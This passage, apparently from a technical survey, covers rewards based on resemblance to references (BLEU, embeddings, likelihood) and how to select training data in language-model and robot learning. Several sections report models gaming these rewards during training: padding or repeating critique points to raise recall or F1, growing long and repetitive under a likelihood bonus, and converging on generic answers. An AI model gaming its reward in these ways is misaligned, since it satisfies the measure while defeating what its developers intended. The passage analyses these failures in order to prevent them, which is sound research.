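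The likelihood rule scores the model's reasoning without using the model's answer. In *RLPR* (2025), the model writes its reasoning and then an answer. A program replaces the answer with the reference and records the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference after that reasoning. The token "1937" is much more probable after reasoning that arrives at 1937 than after reasoning that arrives at 1973, so this rule would probably favour the correct model.

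The token probabilities still have to be combined into one number. *RLPR* uses their plain average because it found the geometric mean noisy and too sensitive to synonyms. Suppose a reference has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the last being an unusual synonym. Raising the synonym's probability to 0.05 raises the geometric mean from 0.20 to 0.34, but the average only from 0.60 to 0.62.

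### BLEU as a judge of existing answers

In Chang and colleagues' comparison, BLEU with five references agreed with people 74.2% of the time. Two *reward models*, which are networks trained on large collections of human preferences to score answers, did about as well. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with people 76.7% of the time. For the larger one, with 27 billion, the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its description of the experiment, without resolving the difference. The comparison used 889 pairs of answers, which gives each percentage a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU was either level with the reward models or slightly behind.

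Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was above 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but only 60.9% with one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Always choosing the longer answer did better than that, at 65.1%.

But a strong model's reference can also do badly if its length doesn't match that of the answers being compared. Claude's references were 1.6 times as long as those answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 4.5 times as long, and agreement was only 69.5%. Across the reference models, agreement fell as the mismatch in length grew (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts contain so many unmatched sequences that the useful differences disappear.

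The brevity penalty may be another reason. Suppose two answers have 100 and 120 words. With a 160-word reference, the penalty multiplies their scores by 0.55 and 0.72. With a 450-word reference, the multipliers are 0.03 and 0.06, so the longer answer gets more than twice as much credit for the same overlap. A reference that is far too long therefore makes BLEU behave much like a rule that prefers longer answers.

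With several references, BLEU counts a sequence as shared if any of them contains it, and it bases its length penalty on the reference closest in length to the output. This helps with both wording and length, but using five references did only about 2 points better than using the best single one.

BLEU did well on writing and code but poorly on maths, probably because the same mathematical result can be written in many ways. An answer of "x = 1/2" shares little text with a reference that gives "0.5", while a wrong number in a sentence that otherwise matches the reference barely lowers the score.

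### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward for three small models. Each model wrote eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average of the eight. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of general requests, judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
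| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

(Llama had already gone through a first round of fine-tuning so that it could handle chat prompts.)

The BLEU reward came within about 1 to 2.5 points of the reward model on the two Qwen models and was slightly ahead on Llama. The gains on Qwen depended on what the reward measured, since a random reward barely helped the larger model and harmed the smaller one.

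The BLEU reward compares less well with fine-tuning once training length is taken into account. Reinforcement learning took 1,250 training steps, many more than one pass of fine-tuning. With the same number of steps, fine-tuning did better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. A developer who has the references could therefore do about as well by fine-tuning on them for longer.

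Two checks gave some evidence that the answers were good. The BLEU-trained model did better than both alternatives on two of three question sets when factual claims were checked automatically against web searches. Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%.

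Rewarding resemblance did not make the answers more like the references in every way. The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27% and 52% of their answers with "Certainly!", which opens fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues think reinforcement learning amplified a slight tendency from the models' earlier training. BLEU barely penalized it, since one extra word hardly changes the score of a long answer.

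A smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts compared references from different sources. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 when trained with the original references, about half of them written by people. A set of five references per prompt gave 44.2, and single references from Claude gave 42.4. References from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, still gave 41.9. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 34.6, almost the same as no training.

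Length probably explains the Gemini result too. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but training cut off the model's answers at 512. The model often could not have written an answer as long as the reference, so differences in BLEU among its eight attempts would have depended heavily on their length. BLEU with a Gemini reference had still been somewhat better than choosing the longer answer when used to judge existing answers, but the model learned almost nothing when trained with it as a reward.

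### Comparing meaning instead of wording

Embeddings should make a better reward when good answers can differ in wording. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used them to improve a small model's Tibetan. The reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's output and a reference, plus a fixed bonus for keeping to one language. In translation between Tibetan and Chinese, the trained model's outputs had an average embedding similarity of 0.72 to the references, against 0.64 when BLEU replaced the embeddings in the reward. But only the first model was trained to raise embedding similarity, so its higher score doesn't show that its translations were better.

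A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more informative, because GPT-5.2 also judged the outputs. In translation, the fine-tuned model was closer to the references, even in embedding similarity (0.83 against 0.72), and GPT-5.2 chose its output in 59% of cases, against 34% for the model trained with the embedding reward. For headlines, the fine-tuned model was again slightly closer to the references, but GPT-5.2 chose the other model's output by 51% to 35%. Resemblance may be a better guide in translation because the source text determines most of what a good answer must contain, whereas an article can have many good headlines. After translation training, the model trained with the embedding reward also scored higher than the fine-tuned one on a test of reading in Chinese (47.0 against 41.8).

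Without the language bonus, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues explain that a multilingual embedding may give mixed text a high score. But the run they report without the bonus reached a final similarity of only 0.23, even though it rewarded both BLEU and embedding similarity, so the mixing looks more like a failure to learn than a way of earning reward.

A graded score can help a weak model get started. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, trained versions of GPT-2, an old and small model, on simple tasks such as naming the opposite of a word. A reward for exact matches stayed near zero, while a reward for embedding similarity to a stronger model's answer rose. The results show only the rewards, not how many answers were right. When the task was to turn a happy sentence into an unhappy one, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and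 stayed there while the outputs lost nearly all their variety. Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated answers can score well on this kind of reward.

In software, we can measure value directly by running the code, but when training models to repair bugs, this requires a separate software environment for each problem. To avoid this, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, rewarded resemblance to a human programmer's repair. One version of the reward measured *lexical* similarity, the overlap between the texts of the two repairs. Another measured *semantic* similarity, the probability that a separate language model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the repairs were alike. They also tried versions that gave no reward when similarity was below 0.5. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four runs.

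| Reward | Given the right files | Given files from an automatic search |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Lexical | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Lexical, zero below 0.5 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Semantic | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Semantic, zero below 0.5 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

Removing the low lexical scores helped slightly, while removing the low semantic scores did not. Wang, Lee and colleagues conclude that low lexical similarity is an unreliable training signal and that low semantic similarity is still informative. This is plausible, because a repair that shares little text with the programmer's may be a mistake or a different correct solution, and a model that reads both repairs has some chance of telling which. But the evidence is thin, because the differences are between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points on a benchmark of 500 problems, which is two problems at most. The evidence for semantic over lexical similarity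 is a little stronger, with an advantage of 1.1 points when the model worked with files from the search.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) shows that a likelihood reward, which is the probability the model gives to the reference answer, has the same objective as checking whether the answer is correct when there is only one correct way to write it. Suppose that after some piece of reasoning, a model would write the reference answer 30% of the time. A program that checks one answer gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so the average is 0.3. The likelihood reward is 0.3 every time, so it has the same average with less noise, and nobody has to write a program to check answers.

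The equivalence fails when a correct answer can be written in several ways. If the reference is "1/2" and the model would write "1/2" 30% of the time and "0.5" 60% of the time, a good checker would give an average reward of 0.9, but the likelihood reward is 0.3. Training would then favour reasoning that leads to the reference's notation, even if that reasoning were no more likely to be right. For an essay or advice, there may be a great many good answers, and the probability of any particular one is weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning before it.

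A likelihood reward also depends on having a reference. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus based on the probability that the original model assigned to the new model's own response. Only responses that passed an automatic check of their instructions received the bonus. Training raised the typical probability per token from about 0.22 to 0.51, but the average quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became very repetitive, with the share of two-token sequences that were unique within a response falling from 71% to 18%. Repetition easily raises the bonus because repeated text is easy to predict.

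### When training raises the score

Testing a score on existing answers shows only how well it ranks those answers. Training then changes the answers in whatever way raises the score, and may soon produce kinds of answer that the test did not cover. A score can therefore agree well with people's judgement before training and be badly wrong afterwards.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to compare two answers by writing a critique and then picking the better answer. With only two options, such a model can easily be right for a bad reason. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The paper therefore adds a reward for resemblance to a critique that a person wrote about the same answers.

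Before training, they compared several measures of resemblance on 49 critiques that they had labelled as sound or flawed. The best was *recall*, the share of the person's points that also appear in the model's critique. With the strongest scoring model, recall classified 46 of the 49 correctly. But when they used recall as the reward, the model learned to write too many critical points, and its benchmark performance fell even as its reward rose.

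Suppose the person made four points. A critique that makes four points, three of which match, has a recall of 0.75. A critique that makes forty points, including all four of the person's, has a recall of 1, although 90% of its points are irrelevant. Recall had worked on the labelled critiques, presumably because few of them contained so many irrelevant points.

They switched to the *F1 score*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the model's points that match the person's. The list of forty has a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of only 0.18. With the strongest scoring model, F1 on the main points had classified 45 of the 49 critiques correctly, one fewer than recall, but it was harder to exploit. But after longer training, the model began to repeat identical points. The similarity reward went up, while the model picked the better answer less often. Repetition can raise F1 if the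 scorer counts each repeat. Suppose two of a critique's four points match, and its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If it repeats one of the matching points four more times, six of its eight points match and F1 rises to 0.6. Wang, Wang and colleagues then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

BLEU has defences against both tricks. Padding lowers the share of sequences that match, and BLEU counts a repeated word only as many times as it occurs in the reference. This may partly explain why training on BLEU did not lead to a similar collapse. Chang and colleagues also trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts with a limit on length, so the model had less opportunity to find other weaknesses.

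Checking the outcome also provides some protection. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the similarity reward only when the model had picked the better answer. With this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks (the paper prints 64.8%, which does not match its own seven figures). It averaged 62.8% without the rule and 61.6% without any similarity reward. Rewarding resemblance to a person's critique therefore helped modestly once the researchers had blocked the ways they had found to exploit it.

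The same paper contains direct evidence that a score becomes less accurate as the model changes. Human critiques were available for only some of the data, so Wang, Wang and colleagues trained another network to predict the similarity score for the rest. This network's accuracy gradually declined during training if they left it unchanged, but stayed high if they kept updating it on the model's latest critiques. Updating requires new comparisons with human critiques throughout training, so testing the network only at the start is not enough.

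Scores that do not use a reference also have this problem. In Wang, Lee and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were more accurate on a standard set of existing answers did not always train better models. Training with the smallest reward model tended to make answers longer.

For tasks with many steps, a developer can limit repetition by crediting only new progress. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The model tries each task several times. If at least one attempt succeeds, the longest successful attempt becomes the reference, and a separate network compares every step of the failed attempts with every step of the reference. A step in a failed attempt earns credit only if it closely resembles a reference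 step that comes later than all those already credited in that attempt. If the reference includes opening a fridge once, a failed attempt that opens it five times gets credit for it at most once. The order of the steps matters, as it did in the robot-control rewards that matched segments of a demonstration.

With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 93.7% of tasks, compared with 86.7% for the method that Xu and colleagues built on. When they allowed repeated credit, success fell to 90.1%. A drop was expected, but each figure averages only three training runs, and the full method's results varied by about 4 points between runs.

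Their references also avoid some of the usual problems. Each one is a recent attempt by the same model at the same task, so the model can reproduce it, and the simulation has confirmed that it succeeded. But the method still relies on a network that can recognise a useful step. The method did not clearly improve results in maths or code, where Xu and colleagues think the network could not tell a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

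### Copying style without ability

Many developers in 2023 trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT, hoping to get similar abilities cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with up to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated the imitation models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on targeted tests of skills such as factual recall, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks well represented in the training data. The models had learned ChatGPT's fluent and confident style, and the raters, who often could not tell whether an answer was true, took that style as a sign of quality. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

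Later work on *distillation*, which trains a small student model on a larger teacher's outputs, has had much better results. Wang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a student with 14 billion parameters on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. After this stage, the student solved about 81% of the problems from a 2025 maths competition, compared with 88% for the teacher. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, it solved about 66%, compared with 75% for the teacher. Both tests require correct answers, so the student had learned much more than style.

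The student started from a much stronger base model than the 2023 imitators did, which fits the earlier paper's advice. It also learned from the teacher's long written reasoning on each problem, whereas the 2023 imitators mostly saw finished answers. A finished answer shows what a good response looks like but may omit most of the steps needed to produce one. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

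The student overtook its teacher in programming only after reinforcement learning, when it reached 77.5% on LiveCodeBench. Plashchinsky points out that a reward for resembling a teacher's answers gives a student no systematic way to do better than the teacher. The reinforcement learning stages instead rewarded the student for answers that a reward model rated highly, for following instructions, for correct maths answers and for programs that passed their tests. On difficult science questions, which depend more on knowledge, the same training raised the student's score by only about 1 point, to 69.6%, while the teacher scored 81.0%.

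## Choosing training data by resemblance to target demonstrations

A developer who has a few demonstrations of a target task may also have a large pool of other data, such as recordings of other robots or answers to other questions. It seems sensible to train on the pool items that most resemble the demonstrations. What the developer needs, though, is relevance. Given a training set D, the relevance of an item *z* is

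performance after training on D and *z* − performance after training on D alone

Relevance therefore depends on what else is in the training set, which the distance between *z* and a demonstration ignores.

Suppose the right steering angle in some situation is 10 degrees, and a simple policy steers at the average of the angles recorded for that situation. The training set has two recordings, both at 8. A third recording at 8 is redundant because the average stays the same. A recording with the same camera view but an angle of 0 is harmful because it lowers the average to 5.3. A recording at 14 is twice as far from the right angle as the recordings at 8, but it raises the average to 10 and makes the policy correct.

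### Similar content and importance weights

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier selection methods in robotics compared pool items with the target demonstrations by verbal description, appearance, motion, or states and actions. Each comparison misses something. In one of the paper's tests, the pool mixed expert recordings of many tasks with clumsy attempts at the same tasks. Selecting by state found the right task but let in clumsy attempts. Selecting by action mostly kept out the clumsy attempts but let in other tasks with similar movements. Selecting by both had some of each problem.

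Most of these methods keep the items closest to their nearest target demonstration. Xie, Chand and colleagues (2025), in *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, point out that this ignores how common each kind of item is in the pool. Suppose the pool has 900 clips of a robot reaching for a cup and 100 of it grasping one, while the target demonstrations contain equal amounts of both. If all the clips are equally close to a demonstration, the selected data will be 90% reaching.

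Xie and colleagues' remedy is to rank items by the density ratio between the target data and the pool. In the example, the ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for reaching and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for grasping. Sampling clips in proportion to these ratios would give equal amounts of both. Because sampling is noisier, they take the items with the highest ratios instead. They accept that this is biased, and in the example it would take every grasping clip before any reaching clip. They also estimate how common an item is from all the data, so an item close to many demonstrations can rank above one that is very close to a single demonstration. When they added this ranking to three existing methods, average success rates rose by 4.4% to 5.8% in simulation. On real-robot tasks, the average gain over one of those methods was 30%.

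The density ratio makes the training set look more like the target data overall, but it doesn't measure what the learner gains from an item.

### Similar training gradients

For a small training step, we can estimate that gain directly. The *loss* is a number that is lower when the model fits an example better, and its *gradient* lists how fast the loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases. Training on an item *z* moves the parameters against the gradient for *z*. The loss on a target example *q* then changes by about

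−step size × (gradient for *q* · gradient for *z*)

where the dot means that we multiply corresponding entries and add up the products. Take a model with two parameters, a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of (2, 1) for *q*. An item with gradient (1, 2) lowers the loss on *q* by 0.4. An item with gradient (1, −3) raises it by 0.1, so the sign tells us which items do harm.

*LESS* (2024) applied this idea to *instruction tuning*, which trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. It compares gradients by cosine similarity and can find items that need the same skill as the target task. By contrast, when the task was to judge whether a statement was true, a method based on word overlap picked an item because it, like the statement, mentioned the NBA Finals. An embedding method matched a maths problem with a question that needed no maths.

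Gradients can also reflect things that don't matter. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes them as sensitive to an item's wording. *LESSER* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between the gradients of two training batches mostly reflects a direction that typical batches share, so it subtracts the average gradient before comparing batches.

Gradient methods can also confuse items that look alike but have opposite effects. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones, then ranked all of them by estimated influence on other unsafe examples. The methods they tested, which included gradient methods, did much worse when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests. A refusal resembles an unsafe conversation in topic and style, but training on it should make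 the model safer.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the distance between training data and the target examples predicts the effect of training. They sorted about 200,000 instruction items into ten groups by this distance, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 items from each group. When they measured distance with *LESS* gradients, closer groups gave a lower loss on the target examples in all five tasks. When they used two kinds of embedding instead, the connection was weak, and in some tasks the most distant group gave the lowest loss.

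But a lower loss did not always mean better answers. On four of the five tasks, training on the closest group chosen by one of the embeddings led to better test results than training on the closest group chosen by gradients, despite a much higher loss. The gradients had correctly predicted how well the model would fit the target examples, but that fit was an imperfect guide to performance on thousands of test questions. Two of the tasks had only 8 or 9 target examples.

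### Predicting performance from the data

A gradient comparison estimates the effect of one small step. A *datamodel* predicts the result of a whole training run from the list of items it includes. The datamodels in *DataMIL* give each item a score and add up the scores:

predicted performance = sum of the scores of the included items

The best selection is then simply the items with the highest scores.

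Dass and colleagues estimate the scores in two ways. The *regression* estimator trains many policies on random subsets of the pool, measures how well each performs, and fits the scores that best explain the results. If policies trained with an item succeed 52% of the time on average and the others 50%, the item's score is about 2 percentage points. Dass and colleagues trained 10,000 small policies this way, each on about a tenth of the pool. Doing the same with a large policy would take too much computation, so the *metagradient* estimator gives every item a weight and calculates how performance would change if the weight changed slightly. It works back through the steps of a training run, in practice only the last 100, and takes three to five times as long as ordinary training.

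Both estimators need a measure of performance. Testing thousands of policies on a real robot is impractical, and the metagradient estimator can't use a success rate because it needs a measure that changes smoothly. Dass and colleagues therefore measure how well the trained policy predicts the actions in target demonstrations held out of training. This is also a measure of resemblance to demonstrations, but it is taken after training. An item that looks right but teaches the wrong action worsens the predictions, so it gets a low score. In their tests on real robots, the highest- and lowest-ranked items typically looked alike.

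A good fit to held-out demonstrations doesn't guarantee success, as de Haan and colleagues' driving policies showed. Dass and colleagues therefore checked their measure on four simulated Meta-World tasks. They selected the top tenth of the pool once by fit and once by actual success, and policies trained on the first selection succeeded only slightly less often than those trained on the second. In one task, moving an object past a wall, training on the selected tenth gave about seven times the success rate of training on the whole pool. A policy trained only on the five target demonstrations almost always failed.

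The pool's composition helps explain such a large gain. About three-quarters of the pool came from a learning agent that succeeded in only 21% of its attempts, but the pool also contained expert recordings of the target task. *DataMIL* mostly had to find those recordings and leave out the rest. Across all 50 Meta-World tasks, its success rate was 10% above that of the best similarity method.

The table shows average success rates (%) in two harder tests, where the pool had no recordings of the exact target tasks.

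| Training data | LIBERO (10 simulated tasks) | Real robots (4 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Target demonstrations only | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| With the whole pool (a random sample for real robots) | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| With the best similarity method's selection | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| With *DataMIL*'s selection | 37.8 | 61.0 |

*DataMIL*'s lead was small on LIBERO. It was the best method on only two of the ten tasks, and results on a single task often varied by 5 to 15 points between training runs. The pool was 4,500 human demonstrations with one type of robot and one camera view. All three main similarity methods did much better than training on the whole pool.

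In the tests on real robots, the pool combined up to 24 datasets from different laboratories, with different robots, cameras and lighting. *DataMIL* selected at most 1% of it. In the simplest test, picking up a ball, a method based on visual similarity succeeded 57% of the time and *DataMIL* 50%, a difference of one success in 14 attempts. *DataMIL* was clearly ahead in the other three tests. In one of these, which used a type of robot absent from the pool, success rose from 33% with the target demonstrations alone to 64% with *DataMIL*'s selection, compared with 46% for the best similarity methods. The recordings that helped showed quite different robots working at a table. These figures come from one training run per method and about 100 attempts in all, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

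### Using the robot's own successes and failures

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, replace fit to demonstrations with the outcomes of trial runs. They train a policy, let it attempt the task, and record each outcome as +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how much each demonstration raised the probability of the actions the robot took. A demonstration's score is

average over runs of (outcome × the demonstration's effect on the actions in that run)

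Suppose a demonstration has an effect of 0.2 in each of six successful runs and 0.5 in each of four failed ones. Its score is (6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.5)/10 = −0.08, so the developer should remove it, even though it contributed to all six successes. The ranking stabilized after 25 to 100 runs, depending on the task.

The demonstrations were all successful, so their outcomes could not have been used to choose among them. In one test, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time, so there were no successful runs to compare the demonstrations with. A method that favoured consistent demonstrations kept too many of the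 sliding ones. After selection with *CUPID*, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. *CUPID* was also used to trace the bookshelf robot's mistakes to the background colour.

In simulated tasks with demonstrations of mixed quality, similarity to the states in successful runs was a poor guide for choosing training data, since failed runs passed through similar states. People's ratings of the demonstrations were not reliable either. Policies trained on the highest-rated data often performed only as well as, or worse than, those trained on *CUPID*'s selection. How much selection helped depended on the task. About 15% of the data was enough to learn to lift an object, so most of those demonstrations were redundant. In another task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

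*CUPID* and *DataMIL* both score items separately, so they handle redundancy poorly. Suppose a pool contains 50 copies of the only useful demonstration. A random tenth of the pool will contain at least one copy 99.5% of the time, so adding any one copy hardly ever changes the result. The regression estimator would give each copy a score near zero, and the developer might discard all 50. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection ignores such interactions between demonstrations.

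### Why simple similarity can do well

For language models, simple similarity has sometimes done better than more elaborate methods. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 items for each of seven tests, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million. Their method, RDS+, compares items by the internal activations they produce in the model to be trained. The table shows average scores for Llama 2 7B.

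| Selection method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| NV-Embed embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| *LESS* gradients | 44.2 | too expensive |
| Items the model finds most surprising | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ improved with the larger pool, as we would expect of matching. Choosing the most surprising items did even worse, probably because a larger pool also contains more items whose errors or other flaws make them surprising. The choice of embedding mattered a lot. NV-Embed topped a general ranking of embedding models at the time, but with the larger pool it did little better than random selection.

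Nearly two-thirds of RDS+'s lead over random selection in the larger pool came from two of the seven tests, school maths and open-ended chat. Both reward a particular kind of answer, such as worked steps in maths, and selecting by similarity can find more answers of that kind. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 items for all seven tests at once, RDS+ scored 50.9, compared with 47.5 for random selection and 49.5 for a mixture people had assembled.

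In Nayak and colleagues' tests, how RDS+ compared with *LESS* depended on the data pool. With one pool, *LESS* did best on three of five tasks. With a newer pool, RDS+ and ordinary embeddings often matched or beat *LESS* on three tasks. Nayak and colleagues suspect that length affected the results, since the embedding methods chose longer items. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that, for large models, training on data selected by embedding similarity beat training on all the data, but that nobody yet understands well why this works.

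A likely reason is that in these pools, an item on the right topic usually also has an acceptable answer. The same holds for LIBERO's human demonstrations, where selecting by similarity did nearly as well as *DataMIL*. It does not hold for the clumsy attempts in Meta-World or the refusals in *DATE-LM*, where items with nearly the same content had opposite effects. The problem with the unfamiliar robot was different because no item in the pool was a close match, so the developer had to know which of many distant items would still help.

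Any selection method also has less to gain when the developer can train on much of a good pool. Nayak and colleagues prove an upper limit on the advantage of the closest possible selection over a random one, and this limit falls as the selection grows. In their experiments, random selection was often competitive once the selection reached 10,000 items. On one difficult test, the newer model Qwen3 4B did better with no further training than after training on any of the selections.

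## Testing a resemblance score against measured outcomes

A developer has to measure some outcomes to find out whether a resemblance score is a guide to value on a particular task. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, did this with a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained several kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, then scored each policy by its error, the average gap between its actions and the demonstrator's on 25 further demonstrations. The arm then made 930 real attempts. Across five sets of policies trained on 200 demonstrations, lower error went with less success (rank correlation +0.90 between error and success). The kind of policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, and it failed mostly because the arm never moved.

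A developer with a score like this and a limited number of real attempts could check the score in several steps, each catching different problems.

### Comparing the two groups

The first check needs no outcomes. The developer lists the features that matter for the task and compares them between the evaluated behaviour and the demonstrations matched to it. For each feature, the usual measure is

(average in evaluated behaviour − average in matched demonstrations) / standard deviation in evaluated behaviour

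Stuart gives a rule of thumb that this difference should be below 0.25 in absolute value, and that the ratio of the two groups' variances should be between 0.5 and 2. The variance ratio matters because two groups with the same average can still behave very differently. Suppose the experts and the system both leave cyclists 1.5 metres of space on average, but the standard deviation is 0.1 metres for the experts and 0.4 for the system. The variance ratio is then 16, and the system may pass one cyclist in ten at less than a metre.

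Stuart also recommends comparing squares and products of features. The experts and the system can have the same average speed and the same share of wet roads even if the experts slow down on them and the system speeds up. Significance tests are a poor substitute for these measures, because discarding data at random makes a difference less significant without making the groups more alike.

In Cowling's study, the demonstrators worked in light of about 500 lux, but the tests took place at 117 to 394 lux. The policies that hardly ever moved the arm did so in 2 of 50 attempts in the dim light and in 16 of 50 when the room was brighter. Comparing the groups can reveal a difference in conditions, such as the light level, only if somebody recorded those conditions, and it can't show how much the difference affects the outcome.

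### Plotting outcome against distance

Next, the developer measures the outcomes of a sample of behaviours and plots them against distance from the nearest demonstration. If closeness is a sign of value, outcomes should get worse as distance grows.

Cowling made a plot of this kind for situations instead of actions, using the distance from the ball to the nearest ball position in the training demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations, success tended to fall with distance (rank correlation −0.53). With 200, every test position had a demonstration within about a centimetre, and that relation disappeared (+0.15). Ten test positions are too few to be conclusive, but we would expect this result if a centimetre makes little difference to the task.

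Combining different groups can produce a correlation that does not exist within any of them. For one kind of policy, ACT, the correlation between error and success was −0.88. But ACT policies trained on more demonstrations had lower errors and more successes, and Cowling calculated that the number of demonstrations alone would produce a correlation of about −0.89. Among ACT policies trained on the same demonstrations, lower error did not go with more success. *WorldToken* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of −0.98 across 50 robot policies, but describes it as an overall trend that does not rank similar policies.

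Mixing different kinds of failure can also hide a relation between error and success. With a policy called SmolVLA, the arm never moved in 47% of attempts, and the error was only weakly related to how often it moved. In the attempts where it did move, the correlation between error and success was −0.81. The developer should therefore plot each kind of failure separately.

If the developer tries many scores, some will seem to work by chance. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, 2026) compared 67 measures with the results of about 1,700 trials in which a robot hand plugged in a network cable. If all 67 measures were useless, about three would still pass a test at the usual 5% significance level. They therefore corrected for the number of tests and required each correlation to keep its sign when they removed any single policy. Five measures passed, but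 only within one family of policies. All five described how short, direct and smooth the predicted movement was.

The plot supports the score only over the distances it covers. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a way to find this limit for models that predict environmental conditions from field samples. They divide the samples into groups and test the model on each group after training it on the others. The limit is the 95th percentile of the distances from each sample to the nearest one outside its group. In 972 simulated tasks, errors within the limit matched the test errors on average, while errors beyond it were considerably larger. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) fits a curve that predicts the error from the distance, for use only within the limit. A developer could set a caliper for the score in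 the same way.

### Leaving out one demonstrator

A score may measure resemblance to particular people. This is a well-known problem with JIGSAWS, a set of recordings of surgeons using a surgical robot, in which each surgeon has a skill label based on hours of experience. Researchers often train a program to judge skill using all but one of each surgeon's attempts, then test it on the attempts left out. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (2026) points out that the program can pass this test by identifying the surgeon, for instance by tempo, and giving that surgeon's label. In *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2016), accuracy fell by 16% when the researchers left all of a surgeon's attempts out of the training data.

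To apply this to a resemblance score, the developer removes all of one expert's demonstrations, scores that expert's runs against the rest, and repeats this for each expert. Suppose an expert's runs average 0.90 when the expert's other runs are among the demonstrations and 0.65 when they are not, and the system's runs average 0.70. The system should be compared with the 0.65, because the demonstrations contain none of its runs either. Comparing it with the 0.90 would make it look worse than the expert.

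The check needs several experts. JIGSAWS has only two, so leaving one out leaves a single expert to learn from. *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks* (2019) argues that the results are then not meaningful. The check also cannot detect a habit that all the experts share.

### Planting errors and unusual successes

The developer can also construct test cases. A demonstration with an error inserted should score low, while good behaviour done in an unusual way should not score low. BLEU failed on both kinds of case in the bridge example, where the answer with the wrong year outscored the correct paraphrase.

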